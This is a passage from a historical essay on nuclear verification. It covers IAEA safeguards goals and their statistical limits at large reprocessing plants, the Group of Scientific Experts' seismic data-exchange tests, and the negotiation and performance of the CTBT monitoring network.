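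A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which is more than the minimum needed for a chain reaction because it allows for material lost in manufacturing. The IAEA cites a 1967 United Nations report for the underlying estimates, so SAGSI seems to have adopted the 8 kg figure rather than calculated it. The IAEA also acknowledged that countries with advanced weapons technology could make one with less plutonium.

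SAGSI based the timeliness goals on how long a state would need, under the best conditions, to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. It advised that detection should take about as long as this conversion, within a factor of three. By 1983 the IAEA was aiming for a detection time of two to three weeks for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. It later adopted the detection times in the table, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* also lists.

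| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Later detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days if already metal | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days if already metal | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | about 1 year | 1 year |

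The agency also aimed for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with a false alarm rate below 5 per cent. It used these rates to calculate how many samples inspectors should take. Inspectors would investigate an anomaly before anyone accused a state of cheating, so the agency expected far fewer than 5 per cent of its checks to end in a false accusation.

The IAEA acknowledged that nobody could derive these values from physics alone. They involved policy choices about how much risk to accept, as the choice of a detection threshold had in 1958. But the Geneva experts had dispersed after seven weeks, whereas SAGSI was a permanent group and the IAEA called its values provisional. The Board received the goals in the agency's safeguards report for 1977, but not SAGSI's own reports, which the agency's staff have long kept confidential. Carlson regrets that outsiders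 can see so little of the group's work, but suspects this may be for the best because the Board has become so politicised. Confidentiality probably made it easier for the experts to speak freely, but it also made it harder for governments to see why one number was chosen over another.

### A plant too large for its goal

The 8 kg goal was hardest to meet at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. In 1983 the IAEA put measurement uncertainty at such bulk-handling plants at about 1 per cent. If that is the standard error for the whole year's flow, a plant that handles 7,200 kg of plutonium a year would have a standard error of 72 kg. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, that the plant draws up one balance a year, and that there is no error in measuring the opening and closing stocks. The accounts would then often be off by tens of kilograms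 even if nobody took anything.

To keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, the agency would have to set its alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or about 118 kg. A true loss of 118 kg would set it off only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

reliably detectable loss = 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,200 kg ≈ 237 kg

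This is about 30 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nothing were missing. To detect a loss of 8 kg reliably, the plant would have to measure its plutonium to within about 0.03 per cent, about thirty times more accurately.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a calculation of this kind in 1990. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Miller arrived at 246 kg for the large plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan. The IAEA used the same formula and had a relaxed target, the "accountancy verification goal", which reflected what measurements at a given plant could detect.

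Miller thought it reasonable to hold effective safeguards to the original goals, because otherwise the system would lose credibility and national accounting might be too lax to deter theft by insiders. The IAEA regarded the goals as guidelines and set a separate inspection goal for each plant, which was as high as five significant quantities at a few plants handling low-enriched uranium. The agency argued that demanding a precision nobody could achieve would be unreasonable. That is fair to the inspectors, but it means that governments could learn little from the 8 kg figure about what accountancy could detect at the largest plants.

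In the early 1980s this was mostly a problem for the future. None of the large plants that handled plutonium or highly enriched uranium was yet under IAEA safeguards, and most were in nuclear-weapon states. At all but one of the smaller plants under safeguards, accountancy could still detect the loss of one significant quantity, although sometimes with difficulty.

Lyman suggests that the IAEA accept more false alarms to improve detection. This would do little for a plant of 7,200 kg. Even with a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, a loss would have to reach about 179 kg to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected.

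### Cameras, seals and shorter accounting periods

The IAEA's main reply was that inspectors supplemented the accounts with containment and surveillance, which means watching or sealing the routes by which material could leave. At spent fuel ponds, for example, automatic cameras took pictures at short intervals, and inspectors reviewed the film every two to three months. Seals on stored containers showed whether anyone had opened them since the last measurement. At some larger plants, inspectors were present continuously to check the flow of material.

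Cameras and seals must have made diversion harder, but the IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that it had no satisfactory way to quantify how much they added to the probability of detection. It therefore could not show that the combined system reached a probability of 90 or 95 per cent at any plant that used both methods.

The agency was also studying "near-real-time accountancy", which uses instruments and statistics to draw up frequent partial balances while the plant keeps running. Less material passes through in a shorter period, so a 1 per cent error is smaller in kilograms. For the same plant, with the same assumptions for each balance:

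| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | Standard error | Reliably detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7,200 kg | 72 kg | 237 kg |
| 3 months | 1,800 kg | 18 kg | 59 kg |
| 1 month | 600 kg | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| 10 days | about 200 kg | 2 kg | 7 kg |

On these figures, a balance every ten days would meet the 8 kg goal. But the table makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out the error in measuring material still inside pipes and tanks. That error matters more when the period is short. Operators could not avoid it by doing a full stocktake every ten days, since a stocktake often took longer than that and stopped production. Most were reluctant to do more than one or two a year.

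Shorter periods also help much more against a sudden theft than a slow one. Someone who removed 8 kg over a year would take about 0.7 kg a month, far too little to show up in any monthly balance. Adding up the twelve balances helps only if their errors are independent and partly cancel out, which lowers the standard error for the year to about 21 kg and the reliably detectable loss to about 68 kg. If the same badly calibrated instrument causes the error every month, the detectable loss is 237 kg again. The IAEA considered slow diversion more likely than sudden diversion, although it thought both improbable.

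Several later cases show how hard it was to explain a discrepancy at a real plant. Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan that opened in 1988. By 1994 its accounts were about 69 kg short. The operator believed that powder had stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments for measuring this residue had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, too large to rule out the loss of a significant quantity with 95 per cent confidence. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing and cleaning old equipment and installing new units, and in 1996 it reported that the difference was below 10 kg.

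In 2001, Euratom and the operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. A leak later released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant, and the accounts showed no anomaly until eight months after it began. The accounting staff still noticed the loss before any of the safety instruments revealed it. But eight months would give a diverter a lot of time, and the timeliness goal for separated plutonium is one month. Neither case involved any known diversion, but both suggest that the IAEA was too optimistic about how quickly better accounting would close the gap.

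### The same rules for every declared plant

By the late 1980s the IAEA was more concerned with consistency. Jon Jennekens, who became head of its safeguards department in 1987, wanted inspectors to apply the same rules worldwide. He started a project to write them, and Larrimore, its technical secretary, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that it took three years. SAGSI contributed inspection guidelines for NPT agreements in 1988, and a symposium abstract, *The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation* (2014), credits it with an important part in formulating the criteria.

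The resulting Safeguards Criteria, which took effect in 1991, listed what inspectors had to do at each type of facility before the agency could draw its conclusions. The agency also used them to evaluate its own performance. The rules were uniform, which protected the agency against charges of favouritism and mattered to states that had insisted on equal treatment since 1970. But, as Carlson points out, inspectors therefore spent most of their effort in the countries with the largest nuclear industries rather than where the risk of a weapons programme was highest. The model agreement allowed the IAEA to take a country's circumstances into account, but the agency had made little use of this.

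All these numbers applied to material that a state had declared. The IAEA's formal responsibilities were wider, because the agreements covered all nuclear material in peaceful use. If a state's information was inadequate, the IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had to consult the state first and take any disagreement to the Board. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that, in practice, the model agreement essentially limited inspectors to points in declared facilities and gave them little information about the rest of the country.

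The IAEA had reasoned in 1983 that the risk of detection should lead a state that wanted nuclear weapons not to divert declared material. Such a state could instead leave the treaty openly or, in breach of its obligations, build plants that inspectors did not know about. Better accountancy at declared plants therefore made secret ones relatively more attractive, but inspectors did not routinely look for them. Larrimore later defended the criteria as well suited to states that meant to keep their promises, but accepted that they were not enough for other states. Iraq's hidden weapons programme came to light in the same year that the criteria took effect.

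## The Group of Scientific Experts before treaty talks, 1976–1992

Underground nuclear tests were still legal in 1976, and no multilateral negotiation to ban them was under way. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting their own tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. The obvious forum for negotiating a wider ban was the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, the predecessor of the Conference on Disarmament. It occasionally invited seismologists to present papers at a meeting, but their involvement ended when the meeting did.

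After one of these meetings, in July 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, decided that the format was a dead end. Console, who later represented Italy in the GSE, recalls that they wanted the same experts to keep working together under a clear political mandate. Sweden formally proposed such a group on 22 April 1976. Its delegate argued that seismologists already exchanged enough data to detect and locate earthquakes, but that monitoring a test ban would also require data to distinguish earthquakes from explosions.

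### A mandate without a verdict

The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976) contains the experts' mandate, which Sweden drafted. The experts would specify a global network of existing and planned stations, the data each station should supply, how the data would be sent, and the centres that would analyse them. They would also estimate what such a system could detect and identify, but they should not "assess the adequacy of such a system" for verifying a ban. Governments would judge that for themselves, and taking part would not commit a state to accepting the system as adequate. Unlike the experts of 1958, these experts would therefore not have to choose a detection threshold.

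This restriction allowed governments that disagreed about a test ban to support the same group and send seismologists to it without conceding anything. Sweden wanted a ban, but Britain's delegate said at that meeting that nobody could tell an explosion from an earthquake below a certain seismic magnitude, a range he called an "area of darkness". He thought a 50-kiloton test might in some circumstances go undetected there, and that national seismic methods could not adequately verify a comprehensive ban. He nevertheless welcomed the Swedish proposal, because cooperation could improve monitoring of larger events. Canada and the Netherlands supported it too.

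The Conference set up the group on 22 July 1976. Sweden had asked for an initial report before the end of that summer. The group did not finish its first full report until March 1978, and it met until 1996.

### How the group worked

Governments appointed the members, many of whom worked at seismological institutes. Any member of the Conference could take part, and other states could join by invitation. According to the group's third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), experts from 30 states had participated since 1979. Norway did not belong to the Conference, but a Norwegian seismologist, Frode Ringdal, served as the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in November 1982. In February 1983 the members unanimously elected Dahlman to succeed him, and Dahlman remained chair until the group ended.

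By the 1980s the group was meeting in Geneva twice a year, usually for about two weeks each time. Members did most of the work between sessions, at their own institutes. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna report that experts wrote papers, alone or with colleagues from other countries, and the scientific secretary turned them into a draft. The group received more than 200 such papers between 1979 and early 1984.

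Five study groups dealt with stations, routine data, message formats, full recordings and data centres. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) lists two convenors for each group, from different countries. Three of the pairs combined a NATO country with a Warsaw Pact country: Canada with East Germany, West Germany with Czechoslovakia, and Norway with Bulgaria.

The group adopted its reports unanimously. Members had to agree on the main text, but some annexes contained the findings of individual countries, which nobody else had to endorse. Members could therefore record disagreements in the annexes instead of splitting the report as the experts of 1959 had done. Working this way was slow. The group finished processing data from its first worldwide test in January 1985, was still redrafting the report in March 1986, and completed it that July.

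After every session the group sent the diplomats a short progress report and proposed dates for the next session, which the diplomats had to approve. They did not have to renew the group's mandate each time, and the one they adopted in August 1979 was still in force in 1991. That mandate referred to a ban on weapons tests with a protocol covering peaceful nuclear explosions, the form of treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were then discussing in private. Those talks lapsed in 1980, but the group continued under the same mandate.

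### Readings, recordings and data centres

The 1978 design had more than fifty stations around the world, a communications network and international data centres. Stations would supply two kinds of data. "Level I" data were readings an analyst took from a seismic record, such as a wave's arrival time, amplitude and period. "Level II" data were the full recordings, or waveforms, which a government could request if an event looked interesting.

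The division made sense because of how little data could travel. The group planned to use the telecommunication system of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which carried weather reports and reached many remote places. Some of its circuits ran at 75 baud, or about ten characters a second. An average message of readings in the first test was about 1,100 characters long, so it took less than two minutes to send. Suppose instead that a station sent five minutes of recordings from three sensors, with 20 measurements a second and five characters for each measurement:

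3 sensors × 300 seconds × 20 measurements × 5 characters = 90,000 characters

This would occupy the line for two and a half hours. The average daily traffic of the whole first test took only about two.

At a data centre, analysts would turn the readings into a list of located events, called a bulletin, and send it to everyone. Sweden's draft mandate had also asked for procedures to identify events at these centres, but the bulletins did not classify an event as an earthquake or an explosion. As Romney, Campanella and colleagues (1986), in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, explain, each country would have access to all the data and draw its own conclusions. (Carl Romney, who had given the Senate its gloomy estimates in 1959, was now helping to run the American data centre.)

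The group tried out the design in two worldwide exercises, known as GSETT-1 and GSETT-2.

| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of data | 15 October–14 December 1984 | 22 April–2 June 1991 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Data exchanged | Readings | Readings and waveforms |
| Final bulletin due | About two weeks after the event | One week after the event |

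### GSETT-1: the first worldwide test

Small trials in 1980 and 1981 had shown that the weather network could carry seismic readings, and the WMO authorised regular use from December 1983. The group then exchanged readings for two months in a large-scale test, which Peter McGregor of Australia coordinated.

Most stations still relied on people to read the records. Only 15 stations in six countries used computers to detect signals and help analysts measure them. One analyst could usually do a station's work in an eight-hour day, but some stations recorded far more events than others. Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the test, and other stations reported hundreds of quarry blasts.

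Communications caused the most trouble. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), the group's own account of the test, reports that about a quarter of the stations' data never reached any of the three centres. On average, at least one centre received 89 per cent of the data from stations in the northern hemisphere but only 44 per cent from those in the south, where stations were scarce and each one mattered more. The group had wanted a fourth centre in Lima, but the circuits to Peru could not carry the traffic.

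About 30 per cent of the messages the centres received were duplicates, and one arrived 24 times. Each centre asked separately for missing messages, so stations had to send some of them several times. More than half of the replies to these requests came too late to use. Some countries had announced their participation so late that not every centre used their data. As a result, the three centres worked from different data and produced different lists of events.

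The centres also had internal problems. In Moscow, computers punched incoming messages onto paper tape for another machine to read. Many messages received in Washington departed from the agreed format, so the centre's programmers kept rewriting the software that read them. The Washington centre's computers crashed under the load, and in early November it replaced its 75-baud line with one sixteen times as fast. Romney and colleagues considered the faster line crucial to the test's success.

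Needham (1985), in *Evaluation of the National Earthquake Information Center's Quick Epicenter Determinations*, checked one month of the bulletins against 403 earthquakes in a US Geological Survey catalogue. The Stockholm centre had listed 261 of these, Washington 251 and Moscow 161. Even after Needham left out the worst mismatches, Washington's locations differed from the catalogue's by about 50 km on average, and those of the other two centres by nearly 80 km. Some depth estimates, which help analysts rule out explosions, were wrong by hundreds of kilometres.

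The comparison was a little unfair to the group. The catalogue's compilers had waited up to four weeks for data and could draw on many more stations. But the Geological Survey's quick bulletin, published within a week, had an average location error of about 16 km. The bulletin achieved this partly by rejecting events with too few readings, so it listed only 179 of the 403. The group's centres did not filter events this way. Stockholm and Washington listed more of the 403 than the quick bulletin, and Moscow slightly fewer. However, the centres' lists also contained many events that did not meet the Geological Survey's standards.

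The group called the test very successful. That was reasonable for a test of procedures, since nobody had run such an exchange before and most of the procedures worked. But the system would have monitored a treaty poorly, especially in Africa, South America and the Pacific.

### New stations and faster links

Two technical changes soon made the original design look dated. One was the small seismic array, a cluster of instruments a few kilometres across that can estimate where a signal comes from. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, had been developing one since 1979. A computer compares when a wave reaches each instrument, which gives its direction and speed. It then uses the gap between the fast P wave and a slower wave called Lg to work out the distance. If these waves travel at 8 and 3.5 km per second:

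distance = gap in seconds ÷ (1/3.5 − 1/8)

A gap of 60 seconds therefore means the event was about 370 km away. Previously, locating an event at such distances required several stations around it. In an early trial, NORSAR used six instruments within an area 2 km across. Ringdal and colleagues report that half of the resulting locations were within 30 km of those from the entire Nordic network, which had a typical uncertainty of 10 to 30 km.

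Computers could also now exchange data over dial-up lines, packet-switched networks and satellites, so there was less reason to reserve full recordings for special requests. Politics had changed too. In August 1986 the Soviet Union, by then under Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed exchanging Level II data. The following year the group agreed to test a system in which national data centres would collect waveforms and readings from each country's stations and routinely send both to the international centres.

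### GSETT-2: more data and less agreement

The second test took four years to prepare. Members ran a communications experiment in late 1990 and then a week-long rehearsal with 24 countries, according to a later progress report to the Conference on Disarmament. Peter Basham of Canada coordinated the full test in the spring of 1991.

Communications had clearly improved. The group's preliminary results, sent to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), include more than 80,000 waveform segments from 47 stations. Fewer than 2 per cent of messages contained format errors. Analysts used the recordings to find several hundred signals that the original readings had missed and to improve depth estimates. IRIS, an American consortium that archives seismic data, holds the test results, which cover about 3,000 events.

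The network's stations were still badly distributed. About half were in or near Europe, where they recorded many quarry blasts and rock bursts. Mykkeltveit and Uski (1992) studied a region around Finland and north-western Russia, and found that at least one of three nearby arrays had a 50 per cent chance of detecting an event of about magnitude 1.7. More countries in Africa and South America took part than before, but coverage there remained sparse, so a single detection threshold for the whole network would have meant little.

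Analysis was now a bigger problem than transmission. About 20 per cent of the readings arrived after the deadline, and final bulletins were usually a day or two late. More than half of the readings could not be matched to any event, partly because many came from small local disturbances that only one station had recorded. An earthquake in the western Caucasus on 29 April made matching harder. Ringdal and Kvaerna (1993) note that 114 aftershocks were recorded the same day. When so many waves arrive close together, they can be combined into events in a great many ways, most of them wrong.

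The four data centres compared results every day, but only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four, and 60 per cent by at least three. This was awkward for a system meant to provide common facts, because if one centre listed a suspicious event and the others did not, a government could cite whichever bulletin suited it.

Fifteen years after the Swedish proposal, the group also acknowledged that it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of an event. It described identification as "of crucial importance" to governments and thought the new data provided a common basis for starting. Its mandate allowed the work, but identification bore much more directly than data formats on whether a country had broken a treaty.

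### The dispute over Soviet yields

During the same years, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how powerful the Soviet tests were, a question the GSE's network could not settle. The 1974 treaty relied on national technical means to verify its 150-kiloton limit, and provided for an exchange of test-site data to calibrate them (Ringdal, 1987). But the exchange was due only upon ratification. Without it, American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic magnitudes, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

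The rock under the test site made a large difference to these estimates. The 1981 formula for Nevada gives a 150-kiloton test a magnitude of 5.68. Suppose that the harder rock in Kazakhstan raises this by 0.4, to 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would then calculate:

log₁₀(yield) = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.67

The result is about 470 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the legal limit. American analysts corrected for this effect but disagreed about the size of the correction. Adding more distant stations could not settle the disagreement, because each would record the same stronger wave. Somebody had to measure an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site.

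Private scientists set up instruments near the Soviet test site before governments did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismic stations near both countries' test sites. American seismologists began recording in Kazakhstan that July and eventually had three stations there. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in 1985, so the seismologists measured background noise, earthquakes and how well the local rock carried seismic waves. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, their hosts required them to switch off the instruments during nuclear tests. The project therefore could not determine whether the Soviet Union had exceeded 150 kilotons, but it showed that Soviet authorities would now accept American scientists and instruments close to the test site. This went further than their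 1963 offer of sealed automatic stations.

The two governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August 1988 with Soviet scientists present, and the Soviet Union exploded one in Kazakhstan on 14 September with Americans present. Both sides measured the yield of each explosion in two ways. They lowered a cable into a hole close to the device and measured how quickly the expanding shock wave crushed and shortened it, which indicates the yield. They also recorded the explosions at designated seismic stations on their own territory, so they could compare seismic magnitudes with the yields measured on site.

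The experiment showed that each country could measure the other's explosions at close range under rules that protected the design of the weapon. In June 1990 they signed a new verification protocol that provided for both methods on larger tests, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December. The experiment was much less useful for verifying a comprehensive ban, where the hard cases were small or muffled explosions rather than tests near 150 kilotons.

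This bilateral route was quick once the two governments wanted an answer, because they had the test sites, the bombs and the authority to admit each other's scientists, none of which the GSE could supply. But an agreement about two test sites did not give other countries a network they could use or data of their own.

### Research in place of negotiation

The GSE appealed to governments that did not want a test ban, because they could send seismologists to Geneva, support more research and point to this as progress. In 1984 the Conference on Disarmament failed to agree on a mandate for a committee to consider a ban, while its experts prepared a technical test involving 37 countries. The Reagan administration had declined to resume the three-power talks, but American scientists remained among the group's most active members.

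Some delegations raised the issue openly in March 1986. They wanted the group's future work to reflect the state of the Conference on Disarmament's efforts on a test ban, and considered that work "organically linked" with progress on a treaty. Others replied that this was outside the group's technical responsibilities. The progress report to the Conference recorded both positions and did not resolve them.

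The first delegations had a point, because a group that is not allowed to judge adequacy can never tell governments that the science is good enough to start negotiating. A reluctant government can always ask for another test. It is harder to show that the group delayed a treaty. The three-power talks had failed for political reasons, and Washington's opposition to a ban did not depend on the results of the group's communication tests. If the group had disbanded in protest, governments would probably have had no treaty and no monitoring system.

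The group's practical work also had lasting value. Theoretical studies could estimate what a network of fifty good stations would detect, but only tests could show that southern circuits lost most of their messages and that four centres produced four different lists. More than 100 people worked at national data centres during GSETT-2, and some countries ran centres for others that lacked the equipment. NORSAR also taught diplomats, holding a workshop in Norway for the Conference in June 1985 with 84 participants from 41 countries. Console notes that many of the group's members later worked for the test-ban organisation or represented their governments there.

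When the Conference opened negotiations on a comprehensive ban, it instructed the negotiators to take the group's work into account, as the mandate reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, shows. The negotiators inherited tested procedures and people who knew how to use them, but they still had to decide how small an explosion the system needed to detect.

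## From expert group to test-ban treaty, 1993 to now

Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban opened at the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. Unlike in 1958, the diplomats chose the detection threshold themselves. The experts offered them six options. Johnson (2009), who reported on the talks from Geneva, writes in *Unfinished Business* that four were for detecting explosions of 1 kiloton, and the others were for 5 kilotons or 100 tons. The diplomats chose 1 kiloton.

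Some delegates worried that the nuclear powers would treat this figure as permission to test below it. Peter Marshall, the British seismologist who led much of the technical work, replied that it was only a basis for designing an affordable network, and that in practice the network would also detect much smaller explosions. In 1995 the United States and France backed a ban on explosions of any size. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) includes this ban, so it forbids explosions far smaller than its network was designed to detect.

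### How the GSE's design reached the treaty

GSE members themselves brought much of the group's work to the diplomats. Marshall had belonged to the group since 1976 and had taken part in the three-power talks of 1977–1980, so many scientists on other delegations already knew him. Johnson credits him with explaining the policy consequences and cost of each technical option in terms that delegations with few experts could follow. In March 1994, other GSE members briefed the negotiators on their plan for a third worldwide test, GSETT-3. Late that year the negotiators set up an expert group under Marshall, including many GSE members, to design the whole monitoring system.

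The treaty's seismic network closely follows the GSE's plan. Primary stations detect events and provide a first location, and auxiliary stations supply data to refine it. Ringdal and colleagues report that the 50 primary stations came largely from those taking part in GSETT-3. The negotiators asked the GSE to propose the auxiliary network and changed its proposal only slightly before settling on 120 stations. They also adopted its plan for a single international data centre, so they did not have to design one.

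### GSETT-3: a test that kept running

GSETT-3 began full operation on 1 January 1995, a year into the negotiations. It ran for five years, whereas the earlier tests had lasted weeks. Console puts the planned network at 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. By early 1996, 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations, as Frode Ringdal reported in NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

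Sending all the data to one centre in Arlington, Virginia, avoided the conflicting event lists of GSETT-2. By February 2000 the centre's bulletins had listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. It then handed over to the treaty's data centre in Vienna, which had received all of its software by early 2002.

Before the test, seismologists had calculated which events the planned network would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting and locating in each region. Ringdal found that these predictions held where the planned stations were working. He reasonably concluded that the network could achieve the same performance elsewhere, but coverage was too uneven for the test to confirm this.

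The location estimates were less satisfactory. The aim was to place any event on land within 1,000 square kilometres, an area small enough for inspectors to search and equal to a circle with a radius of about 18 km. Achieving this on every continent still required a lot of calibration, because seismic waves travel at different speeds through different regions.

Ringdal also reported that recruiting countries had been harder and slower than expected, and often depended on another country's money or technical help. Some stations and communication links needed improvement before the system could reach its target of at least 99 per cent reliability. Methods for proving that nobody had tampered with the data also needed more work. He recommended that the evaluators be people who understood the system but did not run it, as in GSETT-3. Ringdal was the GSE's scientific secretary and had reason to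 present the test favourably, so his list of unfinished work is fairly credible.

The negotiators completed the treaty in 1996, while GSETT-3 still had more than three years to run, and left the remaining problems to the new organisation.

### Three more networks in about two years

Seismometers are best at detecting underground explosions. The negotiators considered six other technologies in 1994 to cover the air and the oceans, and eventually kept three. Countries had shared little knowledge of these methods, so Marshall's group first had to agree on what each could do. But by January 1996, most delegations thought the whole monitoring system was largely settled.

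Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material. Experts from two delegations worked out how this material would spread in different places and weather. They wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days, and concluded that this would take 70 to 80 stations and 5 to 10 laboratories.

The experts disagreed about whether to monitor noble gases such as xenon, which can leak from an underground explosion and help reveal a muffled one. Every delegation in the radionuclide group except China's eventually wanted to. The Chinese experts argued that monitoring these gases would add greatly to the cost, and that a sensor would have to be very close to an underground test to be useful. The final design has gas detectors at half the radionuclide stations.

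Hydroacoustic stations detect underwater explosions. Sound travels thousands of kilometres through the ocean, so a few stations can cover a large area. The experts first favoured 16 stations, then cut the number to 11 to save money. Six use underwater microphones, and the other five are seismic stations near steep shores, where sound from the ocean turns into seismic waves.

Infrasound stations detect the very low-frequency sound of an explosion in the atmosphere. China and Pakistan preferred satellites and about 60 ground sensors that would detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought the satellites would cost too much, and some experts doubted that software could distinguish a nuclear pulse from lightning. China eventually gave way.

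The resulting International Monitoring System has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, or 337 facilities in all.

| Network | Main use | Stations |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Detecting underground explosions | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Refining their locations | 120 |
| Radionuclide | Finding radioactive particles, and gases at 40 stations | 80 |
| Infrasound | Detecting explosions in the atmosphere | 60 |
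| Hydroacoustic | Detecting explosions in the oceans | 11 |

The experts on these three technologies could work quickly partly because they did not have to invent the rest of the system. They had the same 1-kiloton design goal as the seismologists, and the GSETT-3 data centre proved flexible enough to handle their data too. But unlike the GSE, they had run no worldwide tests to show where their plans would fail.

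### What the experts could not settle

In January 1996 Russia reopened the question of where to put stations. It asked for four more seismic and radionuclide stations near the nuclear powers' main test sites, and complained that its Arctic site was watched more closely than the American one in Nevada. Russian officials later explained that a ban on explosions of any size had made them more concerned about very small tests at existing sites. China objected strongly to closer monitoring of its site at Lop Nur.

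The United States brokered a deal that moved one planned station from California to Nevada and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border. The second move put the station nearer to Lop Nur without requiring China's explicit agreement. In return, Russia dropped a proposal to replace some radionuclide stations with three aircraft that would collect samples.

Negotiators also disagreed about how much analysis the data centre should do. Ralph Alewine, the American who coordinated this part of the talks, put forward three options. Under the one closest to the US position, the centre would do little more than process and distribute data. He presented this as the cheapest option for the new organisation. Other negotiators, backed by Germany, pointed out that it would be the most expensive for countries that wanted to take part in decisions, because they would have to do the analysis themselves.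 Under the compromise of May 1996, the centre screens events by standard criteria, applies additional filters at a country's request and offers technical help. Governments still decide whether an event was a violation.

The experts agreed fairly easily on what an on-site inspection should look for. Their list was similar to the one from 1958 and included aftershocks, radioactive gases, underground cavities and disturbed ground. Some of this evidence disappears within weeks, so the United States wanted inspections to start quickly and with few obstacles. China feared espionage and wanted inspections to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 34 votes. Israel also wanted a two-thirds majority, because it worried that hostile neighbours would use inspections to enter its sensitive facilities.

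Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, proposed a simple majority, or 26 votes if every member voted. China said it would not sign on those terms, and after bilateral talks the United States accepted a requirement of 30. The scientists could explain what evidence a delay would destroy, but they had no technical basis for preferring 30 votes to 26 or 34. Governments had argued in a similar way over three or seven inspections in 1963, but this time they agreed on a number in between.

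The United States also insisted that countries be able to use their own intelligence to request an inspection. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude such information, and both said false American intelligence had harmed them in the past. The treaty allows information from national technical means if it is "consistent with generally recognised principles of international law", which the negotiators understood to rule out espionage.

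The rule for bringing the treaty into force proved the most damaging. Many delegations had expected to require a certain number of ratifications, as the chemical weapons treaty did. That treaty was then approaching its required 65 without the two largest possessors of chemical weapons. To avoid this outcome, most governments wanted to ensure that the five recognised nuclear powers and states such as India, Pakistan and Israel joined, but preferred not to single them out. They therefore required ratification by all 44 members of the Conference that had nuclear reactors, according to an IAEA list. This seemingly technical criterion gave each of the 44 a veto.

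India refused to accept the treaty and said it would never sign. Because the Conference works by consensus, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It had 188 signatures by October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports 179 ratifications. Nine of the 44 ratifications required for it to enter into force are missing. Eight of those states, including the United States and China, have never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

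### What the unfinished network has detected

Signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, to build and run the network until the treaty enters into force. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of the network's 337 facilities (CTBTO 2026).

North Korea's nuclear tests were the clearest trial of the system. When the country conducted its first test in October 2006, the network was about 60 per cent complete, but 20 seismic and radionuclide stations detected the low-yield explosion. Ringdal and colleagues report that the network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, and that the commission promptly briefed signatory states on them. In their view, this confirms that the treaty's verification provisions are adequate.

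The results are strong evidence that the network can detect explosions of that size. They are much weaker evidence that it could detect a concealed test, because North Korea publicised its tests, and a state that wanted to hide one could make it smaller or muffle it in a cavity. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but nobody has yet been able to request one.

### A dispute the network cannot settle

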